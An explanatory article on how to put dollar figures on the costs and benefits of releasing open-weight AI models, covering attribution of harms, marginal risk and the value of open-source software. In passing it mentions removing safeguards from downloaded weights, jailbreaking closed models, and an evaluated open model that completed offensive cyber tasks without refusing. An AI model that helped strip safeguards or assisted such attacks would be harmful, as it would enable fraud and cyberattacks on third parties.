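# Monetized cost-benefit analysis of open-weight AI model releases

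## What it means to put a model release in dollars

A monetized cost-benefit analysis of an open-weight model release estimates, in dollars, how much better or worse off society becomes when a developer lets anyone download an AI model. The benefits include cheaper software, research that would otherwise not happen, and data that can stay on its owner's machines. The harms include fraud, cyberattacks, sexual abuse imagery and some chance of a catastrophe. Economists have carefully estimated a few of these effects, but the other figures are guesses, and there seems to be no complete, widely accepted total.

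### Open, closed and irreversible

A model's weights are the numbers, set during training, that turn an input into an output. A model is closed if its developer keeps the weights private and sells access through an app or a programming interface. It is open-weight if the developer posts the weights for download, which lets anyone copy, alter and run the model on their own or rented computers.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 experts, places ways of releasing a model on a scale from fully closed to fully open. Google's Flamingo is at the closed end because outsiders cannot use it. The public can use Midjourney's image generator through the company's application, and programmers can call Anthropic's Claude 4 from their code. Meta's Llama 4 and DeepSeek's R1 are open-weight. People often call such models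 "open source", though most of their developers withhold the training data and code. For a cost-benefit analysis, the weights matter most because they are enough to run the model and remove its safeguards.

Nobody can take back an open-weight release, because copies survive elsewhere even if hosting sites such as Hugging Face delete theirs. Deleting those copies does deter casual misusers. Mistral released one model, Mixtral 8x7B, over BitTorrent, a file-sharing protocol that no single party controls. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls open releases "one-directional", meaning that a developer can release a closed model's weights later but cannot withdraw them once they are out.

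A developer has to weigh the costs and benefits of an open release beforehand, because a wrong guess about harm is hard to correct afterward. A company that catches fraudsters using its closed model can ban them, patch the model or withdraw it, but it has no such control over open weights that people have already downloaded. Yet evidence about harm is thinnest before release. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the US telecommunications agency, noted in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024) that evidence justifying a restriction might emerge only after models with the dangerous ability are already out.

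### The formula

Cost-benefit analysis means adding up all the effects of a choice in money, compared with what would happen otherwise. Governments use it for roads, safety rules and much else. The UK government, in *The Green Book* (2026), its manual for officials, has them subtract social costs from social benefits and compare each option with "business as usual". For a model release the same sum looks like this:

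**Net value per year = Σ (gross benefit × attributable share) − Σ (gross harm × attributable share)**

The sign Σ means "add up over every item". A gross harm is the total loss involving the model, such as all the money that scammers take with its help. The attributable share is the fraction of that loss that would not have occurred without the release. Suppose scammers use a model to steal $100 million a year and would have stolen $95 million of it with other tools. The attributable share is 5%, or $5 million a year. Benefits are calculated the same way. The share is usually the hardest number in the formula to estimate.

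A cost-benefit analysis also needs to define which countries' residents count as part of "society." The UK government, with a few exceptions, counts only effects on UK residents. That works for a highway, but a downloadable model has users and victims around the world. The net benefit of a release could therefore differ greatly between a national and a global analysis, and perhaps even be positive in one and negative in the other.

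The dollar value of a release also depends on when its effects occur. British officials discount most future effects at 3.5% a year, so a benefit of £1,000 in year five counts as £842 today. A formula that covers a single year needs no discounting, but it can miss harms that build up slowly, and a release has no end date.

### What goes into the entries

*Willingness to pay* is the most money a person would give up to get a benefit or avoid a harm. A clinic that would pay up to $50,000 a year to keep its patient notes on its own machines values that privacy at $50,000 a year, whatever it actually pays.

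Analysts can infer such figures from people's behavior or ask people directly. The UK government prefers behavior because survey answers are often biased or inconsistent. A free download has no price, but economists value parks with free admission by the time and money visitors spend getting there. Analysts could similarly estimate a free model's value from the hours and computing power that firms put into running it. A common fallback is *replacement cost*, the cost of rebuilding something that is now free or buying a substitute. This can greatly overstate its value, because people do not always want a thing enough to pay for rebuilding it.

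*Consumer surplus* is the most users would have paid for a product minus what they did pay. A firm that would have paid up to $500 a month for a coding model, but spends $120 a month on rented chips to run a free one, has a surplus of $380 a month.

A *transfer* is money that moves from one party to another without making society as a whole richer or poorer. If a firm saves $700 by leaving a closed provider, and the provider loses $700 of profit, society has gained nothing from the switch. Transfers like this can make up much of the headline "savings" from open models.

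Fraud is awkward to value because the victim's loss is also the fraudster's gain. If a fraudster takes $10,000 from a pensioner, strict accounting cancels the two and counts only side costs such as police time. The UK government considers this misleading. For fraud against public bodies, it tells officials to count the victim's loss and ignore the fraudster's gain, in line with its wider guidance on crime. An analyst who applies the same rule to AI-assisted scams will report a far larger harm than one who does not, even with the same data.

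*Expected damage* is the probability of each possible outcome multiplied by its loss, added up over all the outcomes. A 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $500 billion disaster gives an expected damage of $500 million a year, even though most years have no damage.

Losses of this kind are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that rare, extremely large outcomes dominate the average. This makes past records a poor guide to the probability, and any error in it changes the expected loss proportionally. If the probability is 1 in 10,000, the same entry falls to $50 million. For a model release, the relevant probability is the amount the release adds to the risk that existed anyway. An analyst who does not trust any estimate of it can instead calculate the *break-even probability*, at which the expected loss equals the release's other net benefits. If those benefits are $200 million a year, the break-even probability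 of that $500 billion disaster is 1 in 2,500 a year, and the question is whether the added risk is above or below that.

Analysts convert deaths to dollars using the *value of a statistical life*, the dollar value of avoiding one expected death. Economists infer it from what people pay for small reductions in risk. If 100,000 people would each pay $142 to cut their own risk of dying by 1 in 100,000, together they would pay $14.2 million to avoid one expected death.

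The US Department of Transportation (DOT) gives that figure for base year 2025 in its *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), up from $9.1 million for 2012. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE), in *Appraisal values or 'unit costs'*, puts a fatal workplace injury at £2,264,000 in 2025 prices, of which £1,694,000 is the human cost and the rest mostly lost output and administration. Even at a generous $1.50 to the pound, the British figure is less than a quarter of the American one. If deaths dominate the harms in an analysis, using the British figure instead would therefore cut the total harm to about a quarter. Both figures value small changes in risk across many people, not the life of a particular person, and it is doubtful how far they apply to a disaster that kills millions at once.

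### Compared with what?

An attributable share makes sense only with a stated counterfactual, which is what would have happened without the release. In this example, a model with no close rivals gives its users $1,000 million of value a year, and its misuse does $200 million of damage. The table keeps those gross figures fixed and changes only the counterfactual. All the figures, including the shares, are invented.

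| Compared with | Attributable benefit | Attributable harm | Net value, first year |
|---|---|---|---|
| No model at all | $1,000m (100%) | $200m (100%) | +$800m, before training costs |
| The same model, only as a service | $150m (15%) | $180m (90%) | −$30m |
| An equal open release six months later | $500m (50%) | $100m (50%) | +$400m, then nothing |

Comparing a release with having no model at all shows whether the model was worth building. That comparison should include the cost of training, which Bengio and colleagues put at hundreds of millions of dollars for a leading model. Once the developer has paid it, the training cost is sunk and should not affect the decision about how to release the model.

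The service comparison isolates what downloadable weights add. The shares in the table assume that most users would have got nearly the same value from the service, and that its operator would have stopped most of the misuse (though not all, because people also "jailbreak" closed models with crafted prompts). Under those assumptions, a large net gain becomes a small loss. Raising the benefit share from 15% to 20% turns the loss into a small gain, so the result shows only that this comparison can produce a loss.

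Comparing a release now with a later one measures the value of having the open model sooner. Irreversibility matters here because a developer that waits may learn something and can still open the model afterwards. For decisions that are hard to undo, the UK government suggests real options analysis, which puts a value on keeping a choice open, but warns that the method needs probabilities for each scenario and can introduce "spurious accuracy".

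How long the head start lasts depends on competitors. In *Risks and Benefits of Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights*, NTIA collected commenters' 2024 estimates of how long open models took to match closed ones. Unlearn.AI said six months to a year, the Center for AI Policy said about a year and a half, and Meta said no general estimate was possible. More recently, Bengio and colleagues put the lead of the best closed models at less than a year. These estimates apply to a laboratory considering opening its best model. A developer releasing another open model of ordinary strength needs to estimate the time until the next comparable open release, which may be much shorter.

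NTIA counted a risk or benefit as "marginal" only if it went beyond what closed models, other technologies such as search engines, and existing open models already bring. This test keeps regulators from blaming open weights for things that would happen anyway. But Bengio and colleagues point out that if every release adds only a little to the risk left by the one before, each looks acceptable and the total added risk can still be large. NTIA also warned that the existence of equally unsafe systems does not make it wise to distribute another.

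### Weighing in words

The two best-known official assessments of open weights do not express costs and benefits in dollars. NTIA wrote its 2024 report on President Biden's orders, after reading 332 public comments. It considered public safety, geopolitics, social harms and competition, and concluded that models were changing too fast to tell whether the marginal risks of openness exceeded the benefits. It recommended monitoring open-weight models without restricting them for the time being. One question it left open was how to weigh gains in safety research or cyber defense against the spread of sexual abuse imagery, which is the kind of question a common unit is supposed to answer.

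Bengio and colleagues also compare the benefits and risks of open weights without giving a dollar total. The closest they come to an overall judgment is that, for models not capable enough to be dangerous, the benefits "may outweigh" the additional risk, depending on how much risk decision-makers will tolerate. Conclusions stated in words are easy to distort. When Tse and colleagues cite this one in their framework for frontier models, they keep "may outweigh" but drop the condition that the models be too weak to be dangerous, which matters most for frontier models.

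### What a figure would add, and what it would miss

An analyst who totaled a release's costs and benefits in dollars would have to state the shares, probabilities and prices that a phrase like "may outweigh" leaves unstated. Critics could then say which of these they reject, and anyone could calculate how much it would have to change to alter the conclusion. The UK government asks its officials to calculate these thresholds, which it calls switching values.

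In air pollution policy, people disagree about whether an uncertain dollar estimate is better than none. In January 2026 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a money value on the health benefits of cutting fine particles and ozone. According to *Cost Benefit Analysis in Clean Air Act Rulemaking* (2026), by the law firm Arnold & Porter, the agency's reason was that the old figures implied more certainty than was warranted. In *Ignoring lifesaving when regulating air pollution*, Lisa Robinson of Harvard replies that leaving out an uncertain benefit invites readers to treat it as zero. The EPA had expected one particle standard to have costs of about $590 million in 2032 and benefits of over $22 billion, a gap too large for any plausible uncertainty to close.

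Robinson's argument is stronger for air pollution, where decades of research support the figures. The EPA's concern is more serious for open-weight models, because several of the inputs are guesses and a total given to the nearest million would hide that. It is probably sensible to publish ranges and label which inputs are guesses.

A dollar total can't capture some effects, however good the data. A net gain of $10 million looks the same whether the losses are spread thinly across thousands of companies or fall heavily on a few hundred victims of fake sexual images. The UK government considers effects on national security generally impossible to price. It tells officials to describe such effects in words alongside the total, and does not regard the total alone as sufficient grounds for a decision. Open-weight releases have both unpriced harms and unpriced benefits, which can't be assumed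 to cancel out. A free model may help a hostile state, but it may also help a country that would otherwise depend on a few foreign companies for its AI.

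## How much of a harm or benefit one release accounts for

Fraud, hacking and software development existed before open-weight models, and most of each would continue without any particular release. Nobody can directly observe the share attributable to one release, but an analyst can break it into a chain of fractions, some of which are measurable.

### The attribution chain

For example, to estimate the fraud losses that one release accounts for, an analyst starts with total fraud losses and narrows them to those in which fraudsters used AI, then to those in which the AI was an open-weight model, and then to those in which it was the model in question. Finally, the analyst subtracts what the fraudsters would have stolen anyway with the next-best tool, which might be a closed model, an older open model or no AI at all.

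The table applies this chain to two invented figures, $10 billion a year of fraud and $10 billion a year of value that businesses get from translating documents.

| Step | Fraud losses | Value of translation |
|---|---|---|
| Gross yearly figure | $10bn | $10bn |
| Involves AI | 20%: $2bn | 50%: $5bn |
| Uses an open-weight model | 30%: $600m | 20%: $1bn |
| Uses this model | 25%: $150m | 25%: $250m |
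| Would not have happened with the next-best tool | 10%: $15m | 8%: $20m |

The chain reduces the $10 billion loss to $15 million, an attributable share of 0.15%, and the $10 billion benefit to $20 million. An analyst who applied it only to the harm would calculate a net benefit of nearly $10 billion, and one who applied it only to the benefit would calculate a net loss of about the same size. Applying it to both gives a net benefit of $5 million a year, which becomes a net loss if the last fraud percentage is 15 instead of 10.

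That last percentage measures money rather than people. If, without the release, every fraudster would have used an older model and stolen 10% less, the share is 10%, even though the release created no new fraudsters.

Honest and dishonest users also have different fallbacks if a model isn't released. A translation firm can usually buy a closed service, so it loses little unless its documents have to stay on its own machines. A closed provider may ban a fraudster, who then has to use an older open model. If the older model is much worse, the release may account for a larger share of the harm than of the benefit. If the older model is nearly as good, both shares are probably small.

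A release may add some harm even when a very close substitute exists. *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* (Williams, Dreksler and colleagues, 2025) examines AI companies that reserve the right to weaken their safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker ones. Weakening them would add no misuse only if criminals knew about the rival's model, could easily switch to it, and gained nothing from using both models together. The paper calls the first two conditions questionable and the third unlikely to hold. The same conditions apply to an open release that has an open rival. For example, a famous model may reach fraudsters who had never heard of an equally capable but obscure one.

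Errors in the chain multiply. If each of the four fraud percentages in the table could be half or double the true value, the attributable harm could be anywhere from about $1 million to $240 million. The errors are unlikely to all point the same way, but a much narrower range would be hard to defend. Usage data from hosting services helps estimate the middle steps for ordinary customers. It helps less with criminals, who can run a downloaded model on their own computers, where hosting services can't record their use.

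Another approach is to model a harm twice, with and without AI, and subtract. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) estimates the risk without language models from historical rates, case studies and expert advice, then calculates how much the models add. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies the method to crimes such as phishing and ransomware attacks on small businesses, comparing a world without significant AI use to one in which every attacker uses AI fully. The result is the effect of all AI models, open and closed, so an analyst still needs the later steps of the chain to estimate the effect of one release.

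### The marginal-risk framework

Much of the current thinking about marginal, or added, risk goes back to Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*. Their framework, which they adapted from threat modeling in computer security, has six steps:

1. **Identify the threat.** The assessor names the misuse, the people who would commit it and their resources. "Cybercrime" is too broad, because finding software flaws and writing malware need separate analyses.
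2. **Establish the existing risk.** This is the harm that occurs without open models. People made fake sexual images with Photoshop long before, and one Telegram bot that used older AI methods produced more than 100,000.
3. **Establish the existing defenses.** A spam filter can catch a phishing email whether a person or a model wrote it.
4. **Look for evidence of marginal risk.** The comparison can be with the status quo or with a hypothetical, such as the same model offered only as a service. In that case the assessor has to check how well the service's safeguards really work.
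5. **Consider how easily defenders can adapt.** They may use open models themselves, for example to find flaws before attackers do.
6. **State the uncertainties and assumptions.** These include how fast models will improve and how quickly criminals will adopt them.

Kapoor and colleagues checked seven earlier studies of misuse against these steps and found six of them incomplete. None of the six could show on its own that open models had increased the risk, though this did not make the studies wrong. Kapoor and colleagues also did two analyses of their own. They judged the marginal risk to be low for automated searches for software flaws. For fake sexual images they judged it considerable, because users can adapt open image models to depict a specific person.

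Their February 2024 verdict on software flaws is now dated. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government evaluator, tested an open model from the Chinese company Z.ai in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026). Given 41 recent flaws in the engine that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser, GLM-5.2 reached 21% of the milestones toward working attacks. It refused none of the ten such tasks that CAISI used to test its safeguards. These results don't show how much damage criminals have done with open models.

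A dollar tally needs nearly all of the framework. The existing risk gives the gross loss, and the evidence of marginal risk gives the share attributable to the release. The step on adapting defenses is easy to overlook, but defenses cost money and belong in the tally. If banks respond to a release by spending $30 million on better filters, and fraud stays level as a result, the release has still cost $30 million.

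The framework does not supply numbers, and an analyst can't add ratings such as "low" and "considerable". The increase in harm also has to be given in absolute terms, not just as a percentage. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) points out that a 5% rise in deaths from heart attacks is far worse than a 5% rise in deaths from shark attacks. Kapoor and colleagues warn that their framework is not enough to decide whether to release a model. It has no method for trading benefits against risks, leaves out the cost of not releasing, and can't cover risks that nobody has thought of.

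### How long the effect lasts

A release makes a difference only until people could have got a comparable model anyway. If the release in the invented example causes $15 million of extra fraud a year, and an equally good open model would have appeared after four months, it accounts for about $5 million of harm in total. The benefits shrink by the same proportion.

For a laboratory's best closed model, this period is roughly the lag between closed and open models, which several groups have measured:

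- Epoch AI, a research organization, combines many benchmarks into one index. For each day from January 1 to May 28, 2026, it took the best open model and found the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better.
- Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) repeats Epoch AI's average and adds an estimate of its own. It uses data from METR, an evaluator that measures how long a task models can complete.
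- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested hacking skills in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, using 70 short tasks and several simulated networks.
- Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, used a version of Epoch AI's index that covers only hacking.
- Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, counted the days that open models took to reach earlier leading scores.

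| Measured by | What was compared | Lag of open models |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best open models, January to May 2026 | 4 months on average |
| Mozilla | Length of tasks completed | 4.4 months |
| CAISI | GLM-5.2, released June 2026 | 6 months overall, 4 on cyber |
| AISI | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro on cyber | 4 to 7 months |
| Barry | GLM-5.3 on cyber | 6 to 7 months |
| Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, December 2026 | 93 days |

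The lower figures may be too low. Epoch AI's four-month figure rises to six months if the open model must outscore the closed one, not just avoid scoring significantly worse. Epoch AI also notes that closed laboratories do not always release their best models, and that open models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them to public ones. CAISI's results fit this pattern on private tests. GLM-5.2 was 6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 on a public programming test and 36 points behind on a private one, although the public test may have been too easy to separate them.

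It is unclear whether the gap in hacking skills is closing. AISI's latest range is lower than the 6 to 10 months it measured for open models released in most of 2025. But AISI had not yet seen an open model match the large jumps that two closed models, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, made in April 2026. Barry's later figure does not show the gap narrowing further, though it is based on different tests from AISI's.

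These disagreements matter relatively little to the dollar total. At $15 million a year, a lag of 93 days gives a harm of $3.8 million and a lag of seven months gives $8.75 million. The lag is probably the best-measured number in the calculation, and a twofold error in it would still be smaller than the error likely in the last step of the chain.

For a developer releasing another open model, the window can be shorter. In Epoch AI's data, DeepSeek's V3.2 came out on December 1, 2025. Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 scored higher 57 days later, and Kimi K2.6 scored higher still after another 83 days.

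There are two reasons not to apply the window mechanically. If the next developer built on the first one's weights, its model would have arrived later without the first release, so the window is longer than the gap between the two release dates. The harm may also vary from month to month within the window. AISI describes the lag as preparation time, in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers have unguarded ones. If a laboratory opened its best model at once, defenders would lose that time, and the model could do far more damage in its first month than in its fourth.

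### When small steps add up

Suppose a regulator allows any open release that adds less than $250 million a year to losses from cybercrime. Twelve releases follow, and each raises yearly losses $200 million above where the previous one left them. The regulator allows all twelve, and yearly losses end up $2.4 billion higher.

Bengio and colleagues warned of this kind of build-up, and *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) adds that shifting baselines could hide it. In this example, keeping a running total is enough to reveal the build-up, because the twelve increments add up to the full $2.4 billion.

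Bookkeeping can't settle how much harm each release accounts for when releases duplicate each other. If two developers release equally dangerous models in the same week, each can truthfully report that its own release added almost nothing to the total harm. The harms attributed to the two releases then sum to almost zero, even if the models together caused $500 million of damage. Williams and colleagues compare this to a worker exposed to asbestos at five mines, when exposure at any two is enough to cause cancer. No single mine was necessary to cause the cancer, yet courts in some jurisdictions would hold all five liable.

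The same problem came up in an argument over *marginal risk is bs*, a forum post attacking the use of marginal risk in AI policy. A commenter replied with a hypothetical case in which each developer has an 80% chance of building an AI able to kill everyone, and the first to succeed has a 90% chance of failing to make it safe. The risk of disaster is 86% with two developers and 89% with three. As the commenter says, the third developer adds only about 3 percentage points, so it could call its marginal risk small even though disaster is very likely.

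The case for marginal accounting is that it measures the effect of a single developer's decision. A developer can't undo other companies' releases, and keeping its own weights private when an equal model is already available may deprive users of some benefit while protecting few people. Williams and colleagues consider marginal risk a generally sensible measure, and easier to estimate than total risk. But they object to using competitors' models as the baseline, because this lets the least careful company set the standard for everyone.

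A government deciding on a rule for all open releases needs a different baseline, one that stays fixed so that the analysis includes the change accumulated over many releases. *Distinguishing Pre-AI and Post-AI Baselines in Marginal Risk Reporting* separates a "pre-AI" baseline, such as the technology of 2023, from a "post-AI" one that includes the riskiest models already available. It finds that developers use the two inconsistently and recommends that they state which one they are using.

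The choice of comparison can reverse the result. The invented fraud and translation figures can also be used to compare the world as it is with one in which nobody had ever released an open-weight model. The step for "this model" then drops out, and the only fallbacks are closed models and no AI. Suppose that 40% of the $600 million of fraud would not have happened in that world, because closed providers would have stopped much of it. Suppose also that only 15% of the $1 billion of translation value would have been lost, because most businesses would have bought a closed service. The harm is then $240 million and the benefit $150 million, a net loss of $90 million, whereas the single release had a net gain of $5 million. If the benefit share were 25%, there would be a net gain of $10 million. Counting all open releases together increases both the harm and the benefit, and it does not by itself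 show that open models are harmful.

### Harm and the number of users

The attribution chain assumes that harm is proportional to use, so that a model behind 5% of the misuse causes 5% of the damage. This is roughly true of some harms. Williams and colleagues, for example, expect accidents such as bad health advice to increase with the number of people exposed.

Other harms grow faster than use. Kapoor and colleagues note that AI-generated images of child sexual abuse may overwhelm the police. If investigators can examine 10,000 images a month and already receive 9,500, another 500 cause little delay, but every image after that delays a case that might involve a real child. Harm can also grow more slowly than use. Doubling the number of fraudsters does not double the number of gullible victims they find, and wider access to a model that finds software flaws may reduce the damage if defenders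 fix the flaws before attackers exploit them.

Rare disasters cause a further problem because one user can wipe out everyone's gains. Suppose that each laboratory using a biology model produces $10 million of benefits, with a 1% chance of an accident that destroys the gains of all the laboratories and costs another $500 million. With one laboratory, the expected value is a gain of $4.9 million. With 200, the chance of at least one accident is 87%, and the expected value is a loss of $165 million. This invented example shows why it can be reasonable to let a few specialists use a tool but oppose giving it to everyone. For harms like this, an analyst has to estimate the difference in total loss with and without the release, because multiplying an average loss by a share of users gives the wrong answer.

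## What open-source software is worth

The attribution chain starts from a gross benefit, but data on open-weight models are scarce. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) found few studies of the models' economic impact and inferred their possible value partly from figures for open-source software, whose code anyone can read, change and reuse, usually for free. The best-known study of that software's value gives two figures, $4.15 billion and $8.8 trillion, which differ almost entirely because of one assumption about what firms would do without the software.

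### Why GDP misses free software

Gross domestic product (GDP), the value of what a country produces in a year, counts most products at their price multiplied by the quantity sold. Open-source software usually has a price of zero, and nobody knows the quantity because users can copy it without telling anyone, as the economist Manuel Hoffmann explains in *Public property as an economic factor* (2025). If a company replaces a $10,000-a-year database with a free one that works just as well, it loses nothing, but $10,000 of annual sales disappears from the statistics. The free database affects GDP only through what the company produces with it. In a 2026 conference talk, summarized in Open edX's *Collaborate on the Core, Compete on the Edges*, Hoffmann's co-author Frank Nagle therefore compared open-source software to dark matter, which astronomers detect by its effect on things they can see.

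With no price to go by, early estimates valued open-source software at the cost of rewriting its code. Villa (2024), in *Eight triiiiiilllion dollars*, recalls one that put the cost of recreating Debian, a free operating system, at $1 billion to $2 billion as of 2000. There was no good way to tell how many people used Debian.

Web servers, the programs that deliver web pages, are easier to count because they are visible on the internet. Greenstein and Nagle counted the public servers in the United States that ran the free program Apache and priced them at the license fees of commercial equivalents. *The impact of Open Source Software and Hardware on technological independence* (Blind, Böhm and colleagues, 2021) reports that their estimates ran from $514 million to $12.8 billion, with a middle figure of $2 billion. The price was evidently very uncertain even though the number of servers was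 known.

### From $4.15 billion to $8.8 trillion

*The Value of Open Source Software* (2024), a Harvard Business School working paper by Hoffmann, Nagle and Yanuo Zhou, estimates price and quantity for the most widely used packages.

The study prices the packages at replacement cost. A standard formula called COCOMO II converts the number of lines of code into months of programmers' work, and wages convert the months into dollars. heise online's *Harvard study* reports that the wages came from the 30 countries with the most users of GitHub, the largest site for sharing code. Writing all the packages once would cost $4.15 billion.

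Estimates of this kind depend heavily on how the analyst measures the work. Blind and colleagues applied COCOMO II to the 30 million changes that developers in the EU made to code on GitHub in 2018. They counted each change as a single line and got about 16,300 years of work, costing €937 million. They also multiplied the number of contributors by a full year's pay, which gave €14.5 billion for the same year. The true cost is probably much nearer the lower figure, since studies suggest that contributors spend at most a tenth of their time on open-source code. *A Toolkit for Measuring the Impacts of Public Funding on Open Source* (2024) adds that counting lines ignores maintenance and non-technical work.

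To estimate how widely open-source software is used, Hoffmann and his co-authors combined Census II, which records the open-source code inside software that companies sell, with BuiltWith, which records the open-source code in companies' websites. They then multiplied the cost of writing each package by the number of firms using it, as if every firm had to write its own copy. That gives $8.8 trillion, about 2,100 times the cost of writing every package once.

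An invented example with three packages shows where such a large multiple comes from:

| Package | Cost to write once | Firms using it | Cost if each firm writes its own |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $1m | 6,000 | $6bn |
| B | $3m | 500 | $1.5bn |
| C | $1m | 2,500 | $2.5bn |
| Total | $5m | | $10bn |

The second total is 2,000 times the first. This multiple is the average number of firms using a package, with expensive packages counting for more.

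Code written in the programming language Go accounts for over half of the $8.8 trillion total. According to heise online, writing that code once would cost $803 million, but having every user rewrite it would cost more than $5 trillion, over 6,000 times as much. If the datasets overstate how many firms use Go packages, the total could be much lower.

The paper also concludes that without open-source software, firms would have to spend about 3.5 times as much on software as they do now. It adds the $8.8 trillion to the $3.4 trillion that firms spent on software in 2020. But the $8.8 trillion is a one-time cost, while the $3.4 trillion is one year's spending. If firms spread the rewriting over ten years, it would cost $880 billion a year and raise their spending by about 26%, before any maintenance.

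### Would every firm write its own?

In *Questioning "The Value of Open Source Software"* (2024), Chad Whitacre, who ran a software company's open-source program, objects to the $8.8 trillion figure. He argues that if firms could no longer use open-source software, most would buy software rather than build their own. In a forum post, he gives the example of curl, a small program for transferring data. Tens of thousands of companies probably use it, and it is hard to believe that each would write its own version when one company could write it and sell it to the rest.

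The Harvard paper considers this possibility in an appendix. Its estimate, as Whitacre reads it, is $177 million if one firm recreates each package and sells it. The paper gives this estimate less emphasis because data on what such sellers would charge are lacking, which is a fair reason to distrust it. The estimate is also less than 5% of what the code would cost to write, so if it is a one-time total, the sellers would lose money and nobody would write the software. But the weakness of the appendix does not make the main assumption more realistic.

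To see how much the assumption matters, suppose 2,000 firms use a free package that would cost $1 million to write. A hundred of them would each pay up to $50,000 for it, and the other 1,900 would each pay up to $1,000.

| If the free package did not exist | Loss to society |
|---|---|
| Every firm writes its own | $2,000m |
| The firms split the cost of writing it once | $1m |
| One company writes it and sells it for $50,000 | $2.9m |
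| Every firm does without it | $6.9m |

In the third row, the seller earns $5 million from the 100 firms willing to pay the most, which is more than the $2 million it could get by charging everyone $1,000. The other 1,900 firms go without the package and lose $1.9 million of value, and writing it uses $1 million of labor. The rest of what the buyers pay is a transfer to the seller.

The case in the first row would never happen, because no firm would spend $1 million on something worth at most $50,000 to it. A firm that loses access to a package loses at most the cost of rewriting it, because the firm will choose any cheaper option, including doing without. The $8.8 trillion is therefore best read as an upper limit for the packages it covers, and the true loss is probably far lower.

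The $4.15 billion is the estimated cost of rewriting each of today's packages once, which is all that would be needed if they vanished but people could still share code. The estimate is reasonable if the formula is roughly right, but it does not measure how much users would pay to keep the software.

Villa thinks the $8.8 trillion is too low because the study leaves out operating systems and apparently web browsers. Including them would raise the total. But if the analyst still assumed that every firm would write its own operating system, the new total would also be an upper limit, and no closer to what firms would actually lose.

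### Estimates from GDP

Another approach is to look for the effect of open-source code on whole economies instead of pricing the code. Blind and colleagues did this in a 2021 study for the European Commission, using data from 2000 to 2018. They modeled each country's GDP as depending on its capital, employment, research spending and patents, and on the number of changes developers made to code on GitHub.

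One study estimated that a 1% increase in changes to open-source code from EU countries is associated with 0.04% more GDP. A 10% increase would then add 0.4%, or about €63 billion, to the EU's 2018 GDP of €15.9 trillion. Measured by the number of contributors instead, a 10% increase would add 0.6%, or about €95 billion.

These two results are the source of the €65 billion to €95 billion range, which is an estimate of what 10% more activity would add to the EU economy but is widely quoted as what open-source software contributes. The confusion begins in the study's abstract, which describes the range as the result of about €1 billion that companies invested in 2018. The European Commission's press release, *Commission publishes study on the impact of Open Source* (2021), repeats this and then gives the 0.4% to 0.6% as if it were a separate finding. Özcan and colleagues also wrongly credit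 the money to "broader open science initiatives". The study is about open-source software and hardware, and its GDP estimates cover only software.

In *Estimating the GDP effect of Open Source Software*, Blind and Schubert (2023) later used similar data to estimate the effect of having no open-source software at all. In their 32 countries, a 1% increase in code changes from the rest of the world is associated with 0.049% more GDP, and a 1% increase in a country's own changes is associated with 0.027% less. They attribute the loss to the fact that a country pays for its own contributions while everyone shares the benefits. Large countries keep more of those benefits, and their own contributions have a positive effect.

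To get the effect of removing all open-source software, Blind and Schubert multiply both numbers by 100. The average country loses 4.9% of GDP and regains 2.7%, a net loss of 2.2%. But their equation has the form

**GDP = (other factors) × (own changes)^−0.027 × (rest of the world's changes)^0.049**

and multiplying by 100 is a poor approximation for a change this large. If both kinds of contribution fall by 10%, the equation gives a GDP loss of about 0.2%. If they fall by 90%, the loss is about 5%, and if they fall to zero, GDP falls to zero too. The equation can't describe a world without open-source software, and no country in the data came from one. The 2.2% is really a statement about small changes, scaled up.

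For EU countries alone, the same calculation gives 0.8%. A 2023 policy brief from CIRCLE, the research center at Lund University where Schubert works, nevertheless applies the 2.2% to the EU and gets about $400 billion a year. Using 0.8% instead would give roughly $145 billion.

It is also unclear how much of the association is cause and effect, since richer, more digital economies may write more code. Blind and Schubert tried to rule this out with instrumental variables, which are supposed to affect GDP only by changing the amount of code written, but theirs included unemployment, which plainly affects GDP in other ways. Their main equation also implies that 10% more research spending abroad lowers a country's GDP by about 2.6%. They attribute this to foreign competition, but it may be a sign that the method can't separate several trends that were rising at once. They could link only about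 half of GitHub accounts to a country, and the number of changes measures how much code people wrote, not how much anyone used it.

A third method, which estimates savings directly, gives even larger results. Blind and colleagues describe a calculation by Daffara, who started from $468 billion a year of European spending on software development and support. He assumed that 60% of software was open source, which gave savings of $280 billion, and added $75 billion for cheaper maintenance. He then multiplied the total by about five to allow for higher productivity, and reached $1.7 trillion a year. Blind and colleagues point out that the 60% assumption has no empirical support.

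### Do the figures apply to model weights?

Open-weight models share the basic measurement problem of open-source software. As with software, one country may pay for a model while others benefit, which would make the choice between a national and a global analysis important. Özcan and colleagues go further and suggest that open models may have "similar positive impacts" to open software, but the two differ enough that it would be unwise to apply the software estimates to models.

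The assumption behind the $8.8 trillion, that each firm would otherwise build its own version, is even less realistic for models because they cost so much to train. If 10,000 firms used a model that cost $200 million to train, the same method would value it at $2 trillion, although hardly any of them would consider training their own. Large models are also expensive to run because they need powerful chips, whereas a typical code library adds little to the cost of running a server. An analyst has to subtract this running cost from the benefit, and it can't be estimated from the software figures.

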